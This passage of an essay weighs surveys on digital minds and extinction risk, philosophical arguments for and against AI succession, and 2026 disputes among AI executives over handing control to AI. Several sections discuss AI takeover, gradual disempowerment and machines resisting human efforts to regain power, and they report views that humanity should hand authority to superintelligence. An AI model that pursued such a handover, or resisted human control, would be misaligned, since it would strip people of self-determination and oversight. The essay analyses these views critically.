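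The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The group put the chance that someone will eventually create them at 73 per cent. The median chance that they would exist was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

Caviola and Saad then told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and asked how quickly the total would grow. The median answers suggested that digital minds could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years, and as much as several billion within a decade. Going from one mind to a billion in five years means doubling every two months. Such rapid growth is more plausible because a company that made a conscious AI model would probably run thousands of copies from the first day. About eight billion people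 are alive today, so digital minds equivalent to a billion humans would make up a ninth of the combined total. If the growth continued, biological humans would soon be a minority on Earth, even if the human population did not shrink.

Caviola and Saad recruited respondents through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI safety and policy organisations and their own contacts. They warn that the sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. People who dismiss the idea have little reason to join a research group on it or answer a long survey about it.

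A larger and more representative survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues provides a partial check on this bias. It asked AI researchers and the US public when AI systems would have subjective experience, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. The 67 specialists gave the same year, so the selection may not have moved the dates much. But the larger survey used a weaker criterion, since it didn't require human-level welfare, and it can't confirm the forecast of rapid growth.

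### Researchers and the public on extinction

Other surveys have asked about human survival more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) says that the organisers of a public event at Harvard later asked their audience a slightly altered version of one question from that survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from AI models instead of people.

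A team at University College London preferred an open question, which it described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The American figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which also quotes a YouGov poll.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
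|---|---|---|
| 1,321 of the 2,778 AI researchers | Probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Self-selected audience at Harvard | Almost the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models from 33 developers | The same | About 10% |
| Over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries | "What worries you most about AI?" | Existential threat was not a main concern |
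| 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as quickly as possible |
| US adults, March 2025 (YouGov) | Whether AI could end the human race | 37% were concerned |

The question put to researchers combines extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expected people to live comfortably for ever on whatever the machines allowed them might count that as disempowerment and give a high probability without expecting extinction. The survey therefore doesn't show what researchers thought about extinction alone. Newspapers mostly left out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines in early January 2024 as all variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

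Small differences between these numbers don't mean much. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three of the four versions of the question had a median answer of 5 per cent and the other had a median of 10 per cent. The researchers' mean answer was also more than three times their median, so a minority must have given very high answers.

The Harvard audience's median was about ten times the researchers'. The slightly different wording of its question and the rapid progress in AI during the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an evening event on AI risk are also more likely to be worried about it already. The same selection effect could have influenced the results from Caviola and Saad's specialists. The language models' 10 per cent is probably closer to a summary of existing opinion than to an independent estimate, because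 they were trained on what people have written about AI, including a great deal about this risk.

The UCL result is compatible with the 5 per cent figure, because a researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about something almost certain to happen, such as fraud.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology, so it has an interest in its survey's results. The 64 per cent in its survey includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing and people who would never accept it. Only the second group clearly opposes succession. Still, replacement and extinction were among respondents' most popular reasons for not developing advanced AI. About half of respondents expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards.

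None of the questions in the table or in Caviola and Saad's survey is about biological settlers, though Caviola and Saad did ask where digital minds would be produced, and a few respondents mentioned space. These surveys therefore provide some evidence of what people think about survival and control, but almost none about whether they expect humans to travel or what share of a space civilisation they expect humans to have.

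### Would succession be good?

Some writers think human extinction would not be bad if something better took our place, although people who ask about the risk usually assume it would be. Moravec thought that we could be proud of our artificial descendants. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that power will inevitably pass to more intelligent machines, and that we should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, wants us to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would rather it determined the future than humanity did.

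It is hard to say how many people agree with them. Mother Jones calls successionism a growing movement. Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that it did not seem common or popular in San Francisco, although she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that we should arrange for our species to end and leave Earth to artificial beings. Shiller reasons that we have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if we can do so at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves. He adds that we may soon be able to design artificial beings whose lives go much better than ours, and that Earth's resources can support only a limited number of beings.

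This argument is much less convincing for a civilisation that can leave Earth, because machines could leave people the Sun and give up almost nothing. Shiller could correctly reply that a single star could still support an enormous number of happy machines. But if that is enough reason for a species to end itself, the machines would have the same reason to make way for a slightly happier model, so nobody would ever be entitled to keep anything.

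Another objection is that the successors might not feel anything. Schneider has argued that a superintelligence might not need consciousness, and even Caviola and Saad's specialists gave about a one in four chance that nobody will ever create a digital mind. They also disagreed about whether such minds would have good lives, leaning only slightly towards yes. Asking the machines might not help, because the specialists expected a minority of systems without experience to claim that they had it. Faggella avoids the problem in theory by making consciousness one of the criteria for a worthy successor, but in practice nobody has a reliable test for it.

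A successionist can answer that the gamble is still worth taking. If a galaxy full of conscious machines would contain billions of times as much happiness as people could have on Earth, even a small chance of it may be worth more than the certainty of human survival. I think this is the best argument for succession, because it doesn't require confidence that machines would be conscious.

But it doesn't show that we should gamble now. By the earlier formula for delay, if we spent a thousand years finding out whether machines are conscious, we would lose access to only about one part in five million of our cosmic resources. Anyone who cares about total happiness should be glad to wait that long for a better chance of achieving it. The successionist would need to show that the opportunity might disappear in the meantime, perhaps through the collapse of civilisation.

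In Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* (2025), the writer Giulio Prisco applied the case for succession to space, arguing that robots are better suited to it than people are. He nonetheless wanted people to settle the solar system this century, partly because most people still identify with biological humans and partly because the effort would speed up technology. After that, he expected our "mind children" to leave us "behind in a cloud of dust", a phrase he took from Moravec. He hoped they would take along the uploaded minds of anyone who wanted to go.

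In Mindplex's *The elephant at Starbase* (2025), Prisco called filling the universe with superintelligent consciousness our cosmic destiny and duty. He suggested that space enthusiasts could make peace with staying behind by learning to see the machines as persons. That might well comfort them, but it wouldn't make the machines persons. If the machines had no experiences, the enthusiasts would have learned to be happy about machines without consciousness spreading through the universe.

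When Prisco sent an earlier essay on the subject to several mailing lists, the replies ranged from enthusiastic support for biological colonists to emphatic opposition. Six people spoke at an online conference he helped to organise in July 2025. Tipler wanted to leave space to AI, and Stefano Vaj wanted to widen the word "humanity" to include it. The other four, including Robert Zubrin, a long-standing advocate of settling Mars, insisted that biological humans must keep an essential role. These views do concern who should settle space, although they don't amount to a poll.

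Many people object to succession because they weren't consulted. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Torres later claimed in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence to take over. Torres also complains that advocates of an AI utopia haven't considered how the transition would happen if most people opposed it.

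"Practically all" is too strong, since no poll has asked the whole world and some people clearly do want this. But the argument doesn't depend on near-unanimity. We don't normally let someone evict a family from their house because a happier family, even a much larger one, would like to move in. Living people have a claim to decide what happens to them, whether or not they are the best possible occupants of the planet.

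In a good reply that Torres quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that banning AI smarter than humans for ever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". A permanent ban would also take the decision away from everyone born later, who might want what we refused. So people who appeal to self-determination can't assume that refusing is the neutral choice.

A later generation can lift a ban, however, while it can't undo human extinction and probably can't take power back from machines that resist. This seems to me to favour keeping humans in charge for now, even for someone who thinks a worthy successor is possible.

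Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defends human control on different grounds. In a Harvard lecture, he argued that our history of building civilisation justifies our continued control of it, a view he calls "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objected that he had no positive account of what makes human primacy worth defending. People don't need such an account to refuse being displaced. The objection is stronger as a point about persuasion, because people who can't say what they would lose may hand over control with little resistance.

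### Musk, Page and the biological bootloader

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Mother Jones interpreted the post as a vision of AI trampling humanity as it colonised the universe. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented the post more mildly, as a new version of an old warning from Musk, who was still worried about safety.

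A bootloader usually stays in the computer after it has done its job, but no longer controls it. The post's comparison therefore suggests that humans lose control and superintelligence does the space travel, but it leaves open whether humans survive.

Musk has said at other times that he wants humans to persist. In February 2026 he called himself "pro-human" on a podcast, according to The News International's *Elon Musk declares himself ‘pro-human’ in recent podcast on AI and future*. On 1 December, in an interview with Tablet magazine, he said he wanted both humanity and AI to flourish, as Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reported. Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* adds that his Christmas wish was for a bright future in which people travel among the stars. He also said that the probability of superintelligence killing all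 or most of humanity was not zero.

That was milder than his usual statements. In February 2025 he had put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. In an interview covered by Népszava's *Elon Musk*, he did not withdraw an earlier estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, but said we probably shouldn't press a button to stop AI even if one existed. When asked who would run the world once AI had surpassed all human intelligence, he said it was hard to imagine a chimpanzee in charge.

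Musk's statements are easier to reconcile if we separate survival, travel and control than if we ask only whether he is for or against humanity. He hopes people will survive and travel through space, expects superintelligence to spread there too, and has doubted for years that people will stay in control. This is some comfort to people who mainly want humans to exist and can accept a 10 or 20 per cent risk, but not to those who want humans to decide their own future.

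Elon Musk used to argue against succession. By his account, he and Google's co-founder Larry Page were close friends who argued about AI late into the night. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* reports his claim that Page wanted a digital superintelligence as soon as possible, and called him a "speciesist" for insisting that humanity be kept safe. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar argument at a party in 2015, where he says Page complained that Musk treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon. Musk told Tablet that this disagreement led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

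Both accounts of Page's views are second-hand, and one comes from the man he was arguing with. The charge of speciesism still deserves an answer. If a machine can suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering because of what it is made of. Machines might therefore deserve equal consideration, but that doesn't require humans to let machines replace them. A person can oppose both cruelty to digital minds and human extinction, just as they would oppose the extinction of either of two equally valued human peoples.

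### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI leaders argued about control much more openly in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

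Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that such remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees believed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it could do so safely. She also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to humans. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

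Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* carries the full text. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, we should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and the same applies to government by AI. He had mixed views about letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accepted that limits on AI building its own successors may be needed, and accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

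Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report, and notes that Altman's position closely resembled the one Amodei said he held. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar point in September, saying that AI isn't worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and is under human control (*The AI safety debate*, The Indian Express). These executives all publicly reject government by machines.

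Some people outside the companies are more willing to defend handing control to AI. Teslo calls them "handoverists" and distinguishes them from people who would welcome extinction. She quotes Alexander as saying that if we built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Torres describes *AI 2040*, a plan Kokotajlo co-wrote, as a future in which people willingly give all the power to virtuous superintelligences. In both cases humans would survive, perhaps very happily, but would no longer decide where the civilisation went.

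Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for any single decision, since software that drives a car isn't governing. It is less helpful for thousands of decisions taken together, which could add up to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Every executive in this dispute could sincerely oppose a handover and still help cause one by selling products that make each step towards it worthwhile.

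The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's claim that many people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that AI will take more and more control of governments and companies. He says they believe this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. Such a belief can be self-fulfilling, because people who could slow the process will not try if they think nobody can.

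### How well opinions and aims predict the outcome

Weather forecasters can improve by checking their predictions every day against what happened, but nobody can do this for human extinction or the settlement of the galaxy. Even predicted dates for AI, which are easier to check, have been unstable. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. By November 2026, Teslo found people in San Francisco discussing self-improving AI as perhaps a few months away. The groups and milestones differ, but the contrast gives some idea of how far informed opinion can move in 14 years.

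Specialists' forecasts are worth more than a random guess because specialists know things that the rest of us don't. But they are much better placed to predict what AI will be able to do next year than what a society full of AI will choose to do with a galaxy. Teslo similarly argues that the builders' closeness to the technology doesn't make them especially good at predicting its effects on society. The UCL team didn't claim that its survey could predict the future, and valued the answers as a record of what researchers worry about.

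Public opinion is better evidence of what people want than of what will happen. Many of the Americans who wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was safe did not expect that to happen. Opinion could still change the outcome if voters cared enough to make governments act, but a law passed in one country would not bind the others, and people's views might change once AI was curing their diseases.

Stated aims can fail even when sincere. Musk says he founded OpenAI to protect humanity from a company he thought was careless about it, but the result was a second leading AI company, and he later started a third. He also has a long record of promising more than he delivers, and Mother Jones notes that Tesla's lawyers have defended some of his exaggerations as "corporate puffery". Executives also have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Amodei's reply came a week after Anthropic's shares began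 trading.

A builder's stated aim would have no effect after an AI takeover, and little effect if competitors forced the company to abandon it. But if one person or company still controlled the machines when the first probes left, their wishes could decide what happened in almost every galaxy within reach. Musk might be that person, since he runs both a rocket company and an AI company. In that case, the outcome could depend on whether he meant what he wrote in October or what he said in December.
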